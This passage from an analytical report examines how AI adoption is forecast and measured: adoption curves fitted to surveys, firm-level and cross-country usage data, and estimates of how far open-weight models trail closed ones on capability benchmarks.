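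AI forecasters also get much less feedback. COVID-19 teams forecasting weekly death counts could check a forecast four observations ahead and correct their models within a month. With an annual survey, the same check takes four years, and forecasters learn of only one error a year.

### An adoption curve for AI agents

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, forecast how far AI agents, which carry out whole sequences of work, will expose 236 American occupations to displacement. Their score for each occupation combines AI's ability at the tasks, how much of the work an agent could do without human help, and adoption in the region, V:

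V = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

This is a logistic curve in which L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half of L, and k corresponds to r. For the San Francisco Bay Area, Gupta and Kumar set L at 0.92, t₀ at early 2024 and k at 0.85. They classify an occupation as at moderate risk once its score reaches 0.35. With these values, 70.8% of the occupations reach that threshold in the Bay Area by 2027.

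They chose k = 0.85, which lies between two bounds. They got the lower bound, 0.25, by fitting a logistic curve to nine annual figures from McKinsey's survey of AI use by companies. The curve explained 70% of the variation (R² = 0.70). They expect agents to spread faster than this because the survey covers every kind of AI. The upper bound, about 2.1, comes from the research firm Gartner's projection that the share of business applications containing AI agents would rise from under 5% in 2025 to 40% by the end of 2026.

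These bounds are far apart. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling would take almost 18 years at k = 0.25, about five at 0.85 and two at 2.1. The lower bound comes from a much looser fit than Griliches obtained for corn. The upper bound is a forecast, and it measures what software contains, which can differ from what firms use. Gupta and Kumar also fitted a curve to the share of job advertisements that mention AI and got k = 0.13, below their lower bound. They gave this less weight because it measures demand for AI workers.

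The forecast depends heavily on the choice of k. In Gupta and Kumar's stress test, the share of Bay Area occupations over the threshold in 2027 is 2.5% with k = 0.40, 70.8% with 0.85 and 87.3% with 1.20. Many occupations have scores close together near the threshold, so a modest rise in adoption, from 69% to 84%, puts most of them over it. Gupta and Kumar did not test values as low as 0.25, which is the value they fitted to the survey. With that value, their formula gives 61% adoption in 2027 and a top score of about 0.32, so no occupation would cross the threshold.

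Gupta and Kumar assume in every scenario that the Bay Area has the fastest growth, the earliest midpoint and the highest ceiling. Its lead is therefore built into the assumptions, although they present it as a robust result that the Bay Area stays ahead of, or level with, the other regions in every scenario.

Gupta and Kumar found no significant relationship between an occupation's score and its change in employment for 2023–24, with a correlation of −0.04. They predicted a correlation stronger than −0.15 in the next year's data and promised to report the result either way. This prediction would barely test k, because adoption is the same for every occupation in a region. Changing k therefore raises or lowers all the scores there without changing their order.

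A calibration like this can support conditional statements, such as how many occupations would cross the threshold if adoption followed a given curve, and it can show which assumptions matter most. It gives no probability that adoption will follow the curve with k = 0.85, so 2027 is a date in a scenario rather than a forecast.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to use evidence from earlier technologies. Langrené and colleagues describe Bayesian methods that start with a range of plausible values for p and q, based on similar products or expert opinion, and revise it as data arrive. Forecasters can do the same for the ceiling. Suppose earlier workplace software suggests that 60% of firms will eventually adopt AI, with a standard error of 15 points, while early AI data suggest 30%, with a standard error of 30 points. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives 54%. The result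 depends mostly on which earlier technologies the forecaster considered similar, and people can reasonably disagree about whether AI resembles spreadsheets or electricity.

A Kalman filter updates the parameters after each forecast error. Because it lets them change over time, it suits a technology that keeps improving, but with only a few annual figures it can't reliably distinguish a real change from noise. Alpay and Alpay recommend measuring adoption both early and late, which is sensible for explaining a completed curve, but someone forecasting from the beginning of the curve can't yet measure late adoption.

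Forecasters can also publish an interval instead of a single curve. *Prediction intervals for growth curve forecasts* (1995) compares several ways to calculate one, including bootstrapping, which refits the curve to many resampled versions of the data. After one year of the two-tool example, an interval for the ceiling would have to include both 20% and 80%. That may frustrate a planner, but nobody would know enough to justify a narrower one. Intervals can also be too narrow because forecasters usually calculate them as if the model were right. Three of the COVID-19 death models had 95% intervals that contained the outcome less than half the time.

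Combining several families of models guards against choosing the wrong one, and the Forecast Hub's ensemble is good evidence for this approach. It works best when the models have different errors. Averaging a logistic, a Bass and a Gompertz curve would not help if all three had a fixed ceiling while better AI systems kept raising the actual ceiling. A forecaster could add a model in which falling prices drive adoption, and another in which some users stop using AI.

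The easiest check is to hold back the latest data and test the model's forecasts against them. This is most informative when the model is compared with a straight line and a forecast of no change. Meade and Islam consider short-term forecasts a good indicator of whether a diffusion model is appropriate. Such a test can expose a bad model, but it can't distinguish between two ceilings until the curves have begun to separate. It also uses up scarce data, since holding back three of McKinsey's nine figures would leave six from which to estimate a speed, a midpoint and a ceiling. A stronger test is to publish a dated prediction, as Bass did for colour televisions. For AI, this could be a prediction of downloads of DeepSeek-R1 or of the date when open models catch up with closed ones.

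## Surveys, websites and usage logs: AI use by firms and countries

No public register lists which firms use AI, so researchers estimate adoption from company websites, surveys and the usage logs of AI providers. They can use these data to check whether firms in contact with adopters are more likely to adopt AI, as epidemic models predict, and whether AI use falls with distance from where it began, as reaction-diffusion models predict.

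### An epidemic model of 380,000 firms

In *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies*, Dahlke, Beck and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test so far of an epidemic model applied to AI. In early 2022 they collected the text of 1.14 million company websites in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and searched it for terms related to AI. They then trained a language model on 3,000 hand-labelled paragraphs to distinguish deep from superficial knowledge of AI. A paragraph showed deep knowledge if it described AI in the firm's own products, processes or jobs, and superficial knowledge if it only gave information, such as news about AI. The model classified 92% of a random sample of 204 companies correctly.

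On this measure, 2.2% of firms had some knowledge of AI and 1.5% had deep knowledge. The main analysis counts only the 1.5% as adopters. Most regions and industries had few or no firms with some knowledge of AI, but the share was more than 11% in information and communication services and reached 6% in the leading regions. It was also high in some otherwise unremarkable small cities near national AI research centres.

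Dahlke and colleagues treated hyperlinks between websites as a sign of business relationships, which gave them a network of 380,805 firms. They measured each firm's exposure to AI in several ways and estimated how the probability of adoption varied with each measure, controlling for the firm's size, age, location, industry and innovativeness. The table shows the four strongest associations.

| Exposure to AI | Marginal effect | Effect of a typical difference between firms |
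|---|---|---|
| Share of AI firms in the region | 0.192 | 0.2 points |
| Share of AI firms in the industry | 0.200 | 0.6 points |
| Share of links that are two-way links to firms with deep AI knowledge | 0.201 | 0.1 points |
| Number of links in the AI knowledge network, scaled from 0 to 1 | 0.259 | 0.5 points |

Each exposure runs from 0 to 1, and the marginal effect is the change in the probability of adoption across that whole range, a larger change in exposure than almost any firm could have. If the share of AI firms in a region is one percentage point higher, a firm there is about 0.19 percentage points more likely to be an adopter, roughly an eighth of the 1.5% average. The last column multiplies each marginal effect by one standard deviation of the exposure. Two-way links have about the same marginal effect as a firm's region or industry, but so few firms have them that they explain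 little of which firms adopt.

Links to firms with deep knowledge had a larger marginal effect (0.086) than links to firms with superficial knowledge (0.029), counting one-way and two-way links together. Two-way links to firms with only superficial knowledge had no significant effect. This fits the idea that firms learn from their partners how to use AI, rather than just hearing that it exists. But the pattern could also arise because firms that already use AI seek out partners who know it well.

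Some of the 0.259 for network position may result from how the network is defined. The AI knowledge network consists of firms with AI knowledge and the firms linked to them, so all of an adopter's links could count towards its position, while a non-adopter's link counts only if it leads to a firm with AI knowledge.

Dahlke and colleagues describe the adopters as a rather closed system. Adopters had many links to one another but were mostly at the edge of the wider network, and only 4% of all firms had a link to a firm with AI knowledge. Among firms with similar positions in the AI network, those closer to the rest of the economy were very slightly less likely to adopt. Dahlke and colleagues suggest that this separation could explain why AI had spread so slowly overall. In such a network, adoption could level off inside the cluster before most firms had been exposed. A forecaster who saw only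 total adoption might mistake that plateau for the limit of demand.

All of this comes from a single snapshot without adoption dates, so nobody can tell which firm in a linked pair adopted first, how fast adoption was growing or how close it was to a ceiling. If a carmaker and a machine-vision company link to each other's websites, the carmaker may have adopted AI because of its supplier, or it may have decided to adopt AI first and then looked for a supplier. Homophily would produce the same pattern, as would a common shock such as a grant to a region's research centre.

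Dahlke and colleagues therefore call their results correlational. They repeated the analysis on a survey of almost 1,400 Swiss firms, and the same kinds of exposure were again significant. Two waves of that survey, from 2019 and 2020, gave weak evidence that changes in adoption were correlated with links to AI firms. The survey makes it less likely that the result comes from a quirk of company websites, but homophily remains just as plausible an explanation because it would affect both data sets.

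### Before and after ChatGPT

The websites used in the epidemic test date from the first quarter of 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared and before most use of generative AI. At that time a firm usually needed specialists or a knowledgeable supplier to use AI, but now an employee can open a chatbot in a browser. Dahlke and colleagues expected that large language models might reduce the need for deep knowledge and so open up the closed cluster.

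Garbers and Gregory (2026), in *The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Across Firms*, tracked firms' AI activity from 2016 to 2024 by using a large language model to read more than three million company websites in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg. The share of firms active in AI rose from 1% to 12%, and growth accelerated markedly after 2022. If every firm could eventually adopt AI, the endpoints imply an average logistic growth rate r of about 0.33 a year. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% would take more than 13 years.

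Generative AI products reached the public just as growth picked up, which suggests that the adoption process changed. Larger annual gains alone would not show this, because a logistic curve also gains more percentage points each year until it reaches half its ceiling. A new product available to every firm at once is a common shock, and a model with constant rates would have to treat its effect as faster imitation.

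Generative AI also attracted different firms from those that used older kinds of AI. Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (*Who Adopts AI?*, 2026) surveyed Danish firms in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of each firm's workforce in 2022. About half of the surveyed firms used generative AI by 2024. Firms with more graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were more likely to use older kinds of AI, such as machine learning and image recognition, while firms with more graduates in other subjects were more likely to use generative AI. A single adoption curve for "AI" therefore combines at least two technologies with different likely adopters.

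In Garbers and Gregory's data, adopters were mostly larger, younger, knowledge-intensive firms in cities, and workforce skills were a key driver of adoption. In a rank model, such firms would adopt first because they have more to gain from AI and can introduce it more easily. A contagion model might produce the same pattern, because firms in cities have more contact with other adopters. The eight years of data show when adoption sped up, but don't settle which explanation is right.

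### Individuals and organisations as coupled populations

People often start using AI before their employers do. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, distinguish two routes into German workplaces, one led by employers and one that employees start informally. Wang, Yi and Harting (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Diffusion of AI*, build this into a Bass model by treating individuals and organisations as two populations that influence each other. With F for the share of organisations that have adopted and G for the share of individuals, a minimal version of such a model would be:

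dF/dt = (p₁ + q₁F + s₁G)(1 − F)

dG/dt = (p₂ + q₂G + s₂F)(1 − G)

The p and q terms work as in the ordinary Bass model. The new s terms are spillovers, through which use by individuals leads organisations to adopt, and vice versa. Wang and colleagues' full model also includes several types of organisation, barriers that weaken over time and feedback from productivity.

They estimated the basic parameters from surveys of individuals and organisations in 45 countries between 2020 and 2025. Spillover from individuals to organisations sped up adoption the most. They detected no imitation within either group, but their panel covered only two years, which leaves little variation to estimate it from.

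Organisations can follow an S-curve without copying each other. Suppose p₁ is 0.01, q₁ is zero and s₁ is 0.2. Then 5% of the remaining organisations adopt each year when 20% of individuals use AI, and 13% adopt when 60% of individuals do. Because this rate rises as more organisations adopt, someone who fitted an ordinary Bass curve to the organisations alone would attribute the rise to imitation between them.

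The spillover from individuals to organisations could be misleading for a similar reason. Better and cheaper AI encourages both to adopt, and countries with many office workers are likely to have high use in both groups. If organisations respond more slowly to the same improvements, individual use will predict later use by organisations even if no employee ever persuades an employer. Advertising caused the same problem in the tetracycline study.

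The model describes past adoption fairly well on one measure. It produces a gap of 5.2 years between the fastest and slowest types of firm in reaching 50% adoption, compared with about six years between large and small firms in the data. Its forecasts remain untested. With the main settings, 50% of organisations adopt by 2029 and 74% by 2033. If adoption eventually levels off at 100%, these figures imply a logistic growth rate of about 0.26 a year. That is almost the same as the 0.25 that Gupta and Kumar got from McKinsey's company survey, and less than a third of the 0.85 they chose for AI agents in the Bay Area.

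Such forecasts also depend on how many organisations stop using AI. A model from the University of Economics in Bratislava assumes that 5% of Slovak firms using AI stop each year because of cost, poor returns or difficulties in managing it. Adoption then levels off at between 72% and 88%, depending on economic conditions. In a simple version with only users and non-users, those plateaus require 13% to 37% of non-users to adopt AI each year. If 10% of users stopped each year, the same rates of new adoption would give plateaus of 56% to 79%. Few surveys follow the same firms for long enough to measure how many stop, so researchers mostly have to assume this rate, even though the plateau depends heavily on it.

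### Looking for a geographic wave

Most of the leading AI companies are in or near San Francisco. If AI use spread outward from there as hybrid corn did from Iowa, it should be highest in California, somewhat lower in the rest of the United States and its neighbours, and lowest on the other side of the world.

Microsoft's country figures do not follow this pattern. According to Resultsense (2025), which summarises Microsoft's research, the United Arab Emirates had the highest share of people using AI, at 59.4%, followed by Singapore at 58.6%. Both are about 13,000 kilometres from San Francisco. Average use was 23% across the richer countries of the Global North and 13% across the Global South.

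Anthropic's data on its Claude chatbot show a similar pattern. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) analysed a million conversations and divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means that a country's use per working-age person equals the world average. Israel scored 7, followed by Singapore (4.57), Australia (4.10), New Zealand (4.05) and South Korea (3.73). All five ranked above the United States and are roughly 9,000 kilometres or more from San Francisco.

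Neighbouring countries can also differ sharply. Indonesia, a short ferry ride from Singapore, scored 0.36, about a thirteenth as much. In a reaction-diffusion model, movement between adjacent places smooths out differences this large.

The pattern does not hold within the United States either. Washington, DC, had the highest use per person, at 3.82 times the level expected from its population, followed by Utah at 3.78, and both were ahead of California. Appel and colleagues found that local use reflected local economies, with more document editing and career advice in Washington and more financial work in Florida.

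A map from a single date can't fully test for a wave, because a wave moves over time. Computer code provides a longer record. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions, which are short, self-contained blocks of code. They applied it to 31 million functions uploaded between 2019 and 2024 to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The table gives each country's estimated share of AI-written functions in December 2024 and the approximate distance from San Francisco to its capital.

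| Country | Share of functions written by AI | Distance from San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.1% | – |
| Germany | 24.3% | 9,100 km |
| France | 23.2% | 8,900 km |
| India | 21.6% | 12,400 km |
| Russia | 15.4% | 9,400 km |
| China | 11.7% | 9,500 km |

The United States led, as expected if AI use spread in a wave from California. But India, the most distant of the countries compared, was well ahead of Russia and China and had nearly caught up with France after a slow start. Daniotti and colleagues suggest regulation and sanctions as possible reasons for the differences between countries. The Chinese figure may also be too low, since many developers there use a different site. These explanations have little to do with distance.

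In the American data, which are the most complete, AI-written code jumped soon after the previews of GitHub's Copilot assistant, the launch of ChatGPT and the release of GPT-4. Adoption that spread only through contact between developers would not be expected to jump at those times. The study covers only six countries and one programming language, so it cannot rule out imitation between the jumps, but product releases clearly determined much of the speed of adoption.

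Together these data are strong evidence against a wave across physical distance, but they don't rule out a wave across some other kind of space. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore are hubs for travel and trade, so they may be close to San Francisco in effective distance. Testing this would require a measure of the links between countries, such as job moves or software contracts, and the date each country reached a given level of use.

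A simpler account fits the evidence so far. Chatbots became available in many countries at about the same time, so no front formed, and imitation may then have spread AI further within each country. In the European experiment by Baumann and colleagues, firms responded to news about domestic competitors but not significantly to news about foreign ones. This result is consistent with separate national epidemics.

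### Jobs, income, skills and language

If distance does not explain why countries differ, the work that people do explains a good deal. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, calculated how exposed 141 countries are to AI. They started with estimates of how much of the work in each occupation AI could speed up, and averaged them according to how many people hold each kind of job:

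n = Σcⱼeⱼ / Σcⱼ

Here eⱼ is the exposure of occupation j and cⱼ is the number of people in the country who work in it. The results range from 0.14 in Burundi, where most people farm, to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has a large financial sector. Singapore, where white-collar jobs make up 74% of employment, also scores 0.37.

The calculation uses no information about who has adopted AI or who is in contact with whom, yet it predicts use in all three companies' data. A country with 0.10 more exposure has about 12 times as much Claude use per person and, in Microsoft's figures, a share of AI users about 19 percentage points higher. At that rate, the difference in exposure between Singapore and Burundi corresponds to a difference of about 43 points in the share of AI users. Exposure also predicts how countries rank by ChatGPT messages per person in OpenAI's data.

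Income and occupation are hard to separate as explanations for AI use, because rich countries have more office jobs. Appel and colleagues found that Claude use per person rises strongly with national income. In Murugan and colleagues' data, income explains 77% of the variation in exposure between countries, while the white-collar share explains 91%. These percentages are for exposure, not adoption, so they do not show that jobs matter more than income for AI use. Someone in a poor country might not use AI because their job offers little use for it, they cannot afford a subscription or they have no reliable internet connection.

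A country's mix of industries can also create apparent hot spots on a map. *AI adoption by firms in Luxembourg and neighbouring countries* (Garbers, 2026) reports that 23% of firms in Luxembourg had adopted AI, compared with an average of 12% across the four countries. Much of this lead came from Luxembourg's financial sector. After adjustment for industry mix, its rate was 14.3%, slightly below Germany's 14.8%. A modeller who ignored industry could have wrongly concluded that adoption was spreading outward from Luxembourg.

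Workers in similar jobs still differ in whether they use AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) analyses face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, conducted mostly in the first half of 2024. It found that 12% used generative AI for work, ranging from under 3% to about 25% across countries. Use was higher in occupations more exposed to AI, and the gap between more and less exposed occupations was larger among workers who had a degree, did more abstract work or had a say in how their workplace was run. The gap was also larger in countries where more people used computers at work and employers provided more training.

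Henseke cites a study by Liu and Wang that links AI use in a country to fluency in English, digital infrastructure and a young population. Another study he cites, by Bick and colleagues, attributes most of the gap between the United States and Europe to differences in workers, firms and encouragement from employers. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* likewise lists electricity, data centres, internet access, skills and language as the conditions for adoption.

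English fluency could matter because AI systems work better in English, which would make language a condition for benefiting from AI. It could also matter because English speakers hear about new products sooner, which would make language a channel for contagion, or because fluent countries tend to be richer. If the first explanation is right, use should rise soon after a system improves in another language, even among people with few foreign contacts.

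These differences between countries fit the rank model better than a simple contagion model, since use is highest where people have most to gain and can most easily adopt AI. But rich countries also tend to have more office workers, computers, training and English speakers, so even a comparison of 141 countries cannot cleanly separate each factor's effect.

### Whether the gaps will close

Appel and colleagues left open whether AI use would converge or diverge across countries, and planned to track the gaps in later data. They noted that unequal use could concentrate the benefits of AI in places that are already rich.

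A gap in AI use can narrow even when the followers are not catching up. Suppose two American states follow the same logistic curve, with r = 0.5 a year and a ceiling of 100%, but one is always three years behind.

| Use in the leading state | Use in the following state | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 18% | 32 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 67% | 23 | 1.3 |

The delay stays constant, but the ratio falls throughout and the gap in percentage points widens, then narrows. Anthropic's index compares places by ratios, so it could show convergence while Microsoft's percentages show a growing gap. Extrapolating the falling ratio to predict when the two states will be equal also assumes that they have the same ceiling. If one state has twice as many office jobs, the ratio might settle well above 1.

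Earlier technologies suggest that ceilings may be unequal. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) covers 31 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. Before 1950, countries adopted a technology after an average delay of 50 years; after 2000, the average was 15 years. But developing countries still used technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced countries did. This gap showed signs of narrowing for technologies introduced since 2000, but grew for older ones.

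For AI, the delay before first use is already close to zero in most countries. Because the starting dates are similar, most of the differences between countries must now come from how fast use spreads and the level it eventually reaches, which are hard to tell apart in early data.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports a survey of senior executives in seven countries, carried out between May and July 2026. American firms reported the most AI use and firms in Mexico and South Africa the least, but respondents expected these gaps to narrow over the next few years. Researchers can later compare these expectations with actual AI use, although the executives are predicting their own firms' decisions and may be too optimistic about carrying them out.

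### The latest figures and why they disagree

Stanford Digital Economy Lab also tracks use by individuals. In May 2026, 62% of people surveyed in the United States said they used generative AI at work or in their personal lives. Nearly 90% of these users used it every week but only about a quarter used it every day, so daily users made up roughly 15% of the population. Bengio and colleagues put AI use above 50% in some countries but probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

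Figures for firms vary even more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one part of the business, based on a supplement to a US Census Bureau survey carried out between November 2025 and January 2026. Pulito and colleagues compare several other surveys, including one by Eurostat (the European Union's statistics office) and one of senior executives in four countries.

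| Source | What it counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau supplement | All firms equally, 2025–26 | 18% |
| The same supplement | Firms weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Eurostat | European enterprises, 2025 | 20% |
| Executive survey | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% |
| Garbers and Gregory | Firms whose websites mention using AI, 2024 | 12% |

One reason estimates of adoption vary is that large firms are more likely to use AI but are few in number. Suppose one firm has 910 employees, nine others have 10 each, and only the large one uses AI. Adoption is then 10% if each firm counts equally and 91% if each employee does. Both figures are correct, but the first is more useful for predicting how many firms will buy AI, and the second for estimating how many people work in a firm that has it.

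The surveys also differ in their questions, with some asking about any AI and others only about generative AI or AI used to produce goods and services. An executive who knows of one pilot project may answer yes to a broad question and no to a narrow one. More than 90% of the firms in the executive survey reported no material effect on productivity or employment, so the 69% probably includes a lot of light use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* similarly found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions.

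Each method also misses some adopters. Company websites understate adoption because a firm has little reason to advertise that its personnel department uses AI. Managers may not know about tools that employees use informally. Firms that answer a survey about AI may also differ from those that ignore it. Only about a fifth of the Danish firms that Pulito and colleagues contacted answered their survey, although the researchers could use official records to correct for some differences.

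Surveys can disagree even about whether AI use is rising or falling. Gallup and a survey by Bick and colleagues show the use of generative AI at work in the United States continuing to grow towards 50%, while a survey by Hartley and colleagues shows a decline. The disagreement could come from different samples or questions, or from people who stop using AI. When a survey interviews new people each time, researchers can't distinguish people stopping from a change in who responds.

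A forecaster fitting a logistic curve to AI adoption would place firms near the start or the end of the curve, depending on the survey. In the Census supplement, firms expected adoption to rise from 18% to 22% within six months, which suggests an early stage of growth. In the executive survey that Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports, only 4% of firms on balance expected to move from no AI to some AI over the next three years. If use among these firms is close to 69%, it would level off in the low 70s. In most of the countries surveyed, firms expected their use of generative AI to fall.

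Survey data are more useful for forecasting if every round uses the same question and method. Pulito and colleagues report that Eurostat's estimate of the share of European enterprises using AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, while Denmark had already reached 42%. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% fits the two European figures with a growth rate of 0.53 a year. A curve with a ceiling of 50% fits them equally well with a rate of 0.63. The first curve predicts 30% for 2026 and the second predicts 28%, a difference too small for one survey to tell which curve is right if the actual path is at all irregular. For 2027, they predict 42% and 35%.

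## Capability tests: how far open-weight models trail closed ones

The spread of capability from closed to open-weight models is easier to date than the spread of AI use among firms, because researchers can give both kinds of model the same test and developers announce their releases. To measure the lag, researchers take an open model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the days between the two models' releases.

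*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, which are for 3 December 2026. It uses the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

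When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It then grew by a day every day, because no better open model came out. The lag therefore drops at each major open release and climbs steadily until the next. If every release started 64 days behind and a new one came every 90 days, the average lag would be 64 + 90/2, or 109 days. Lags at release are therefore shorter than averages over all days, even for the same models. Raschka's lags at release show no clear trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 and 64 for its successor.

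All these figures measure the lag backward, from an open model to the closed model it has just matched. People preparing for a dangerous capability need the forward lag, the time until open models match today's best closed model, which nobody can measure yet. Averaging only the completed cases would underestimate it, because the average would include only those closed models released this summer that open models matched quickly. Epidemiologists face the same problem early in an outbreak, when the only deaths they can observe are those that came soon after infection.

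### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark, or standard test, is useful for only a few years. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call each one "a product of a particular era" and warn against measuring the gap over time with a single fixed set. The research institute Epoch AI instead combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index treats a model's score on a benchmark as depending on the difference between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

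score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all the values of C, D and α together. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. The scale is arbitrary and is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Suppose an open model has a capability of 146, a closed one has 154, and α is 0.2. On a benchmark of difficulty 150, they score 31% and 69%. On an older benchmark of difficulty 120, both score above 99%, so the gap nearly disappears.

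In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about a year, with a range of 5 to 22 months across individual benchmarks. In October 2025, using a new index, it found an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and an average gap of 7 points on the index. The lag varied widely over that period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

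In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months and the gap at 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. This is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, because four months lies well inside the earlier interval and Epoch AI had switched from averaging over levels of capability in October to averaging over days in May.

Both estimates also depend on what counts as catching up. In the May analysis, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark scores and refitted the index each time. It counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. If Epoch AI had required a higher score instead, the lag would have been six months. Kimi K2.6, one of the best open models of spring 2026, scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range from 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi's score was lower,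 but its range was wide enough that it could easily have met the 5% rule. The rule also favours models tested on few benchmarks, because their scores are less certain.

### Which measures agree

Other groups have measured the lag with their own tests. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June 2026, on its own servers and compared it with earlier American models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the same model on hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, on a version of the ECI for cyber tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluation group METR to compare models by the length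 of the tasks they can complete half the time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Test | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| **General ability** | | |
| ECI, counting statistical ties | January–May 2026 | 4 |
| ECI, requiring a higher score | January–May 2026 | 6 |
| Nine benchmarks with public questions | Spring 2026 | 4–6 |
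| Eight benchmarks with private questions | Spring 2026 | 8–10 |
| US government tests | June 2026 | 6 |
| Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 |
| Progress Index | December 2026 | 3 |
| **Cyber tasks** | | |
| UK government tests | Most of 2025 | 6–10 |
| US government tests | June 2026 | 4 |
| UK government tests | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Cyber version of the ECI | October 2026 | 6–7 |

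CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and AISI reached the same conclusion from 70 short hacking tasks. AISI found a longer lag in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it rests on fewer tests. A model can also stall in a long attack because it loses track of its plan, even if it has the hacking skills for the next step.

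The trend differs by measure. AISI found that the cyber lag narrowed between 2025 and July 2026. Barry's later figure is near the top of AISI's range, but it comes from different benchmarks and a newer model, so it does not show that the lag has widened again. On the 17 public and private benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

The measured lag also depends heavily on whether the test questions are public. Developers of open models may train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, or keep adjusting a model until it does well on them. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that its estimate of the lag may therefore be too low. But some of the difference could come from the testing. To keep private questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and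 a faulty set-up there can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which could have helped closed models reach high scores early and lengthened the measured lag.

CAISI's results for software show the same pattern. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about five times as high. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, the scores were 75% and 81%, and GPT-5.5's odds were only 1.4 times as high. The tests cover different skills, so PortBench being private may not explain all of this difference.

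The most defensible estimate for the first half of 2026 is that open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months in general ability. The stricter ECI rule and CAISI's tests both give that figure, and it lies between the results for public and private benchmarks. Raschka's estimate for December is three months, but it comes from a different index and a single day.

### Does the gap behave like a travelling wave?

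In the wave model of technical ability, leaders and followers advance in capability at the same constant speed. The gap in points equals the speed times the lag, so all three must stay constant.

Epoch AI's main figures for early 2026, a gap of 8 points and a lag of four months, imply that the frontier advances 24 points a year. But a separate Epoch AI analysis found that it had advanced only 14 points a year since September 2024. At that speed, 8 points would take almost seven months. The figures differ because the four-month lag counts statistical ties as matches, while the 8-point gap does not. The stricter lag of six months implies 16 points a year, which is close to the measured speed. The early 2026 data therefore fit a wave in which open models trail by about six months.

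The speed has not been constant. The rate of 14 points a year began with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without this ability advanced by only 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November 2026, above the earlier trend (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 159 in April, so the frontier rose by about 15 points in 200 days, or 27 points a year. This figure is rough because Epoch AI refits the index as data arrive. For example, OpenAI's o3 moved from 144 in the October 2025 data to 147 in the May 2026 data. If the 15-point rise is off by up to three points, the speed is between 21 and 32 points a year, still well above 14.

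If the lag stayed at six months while the speed rose to 27 points a year, the gap should have widened to about 13 points. In the imitation model of Baek and colleagues, this would mean that leaders were exploring more while followers copied at the same rate. But Mozilla reports a gap of 5 points on 1 September. At the new speed, that would be a lag of little more than two months, which would suggest that followers were copying faster. A single day is a poor test, however, because the gap in points also jumps with every release. Telling the two explanations apart would require repeating Epoch AI's day-by-day average for the second half of 2026.

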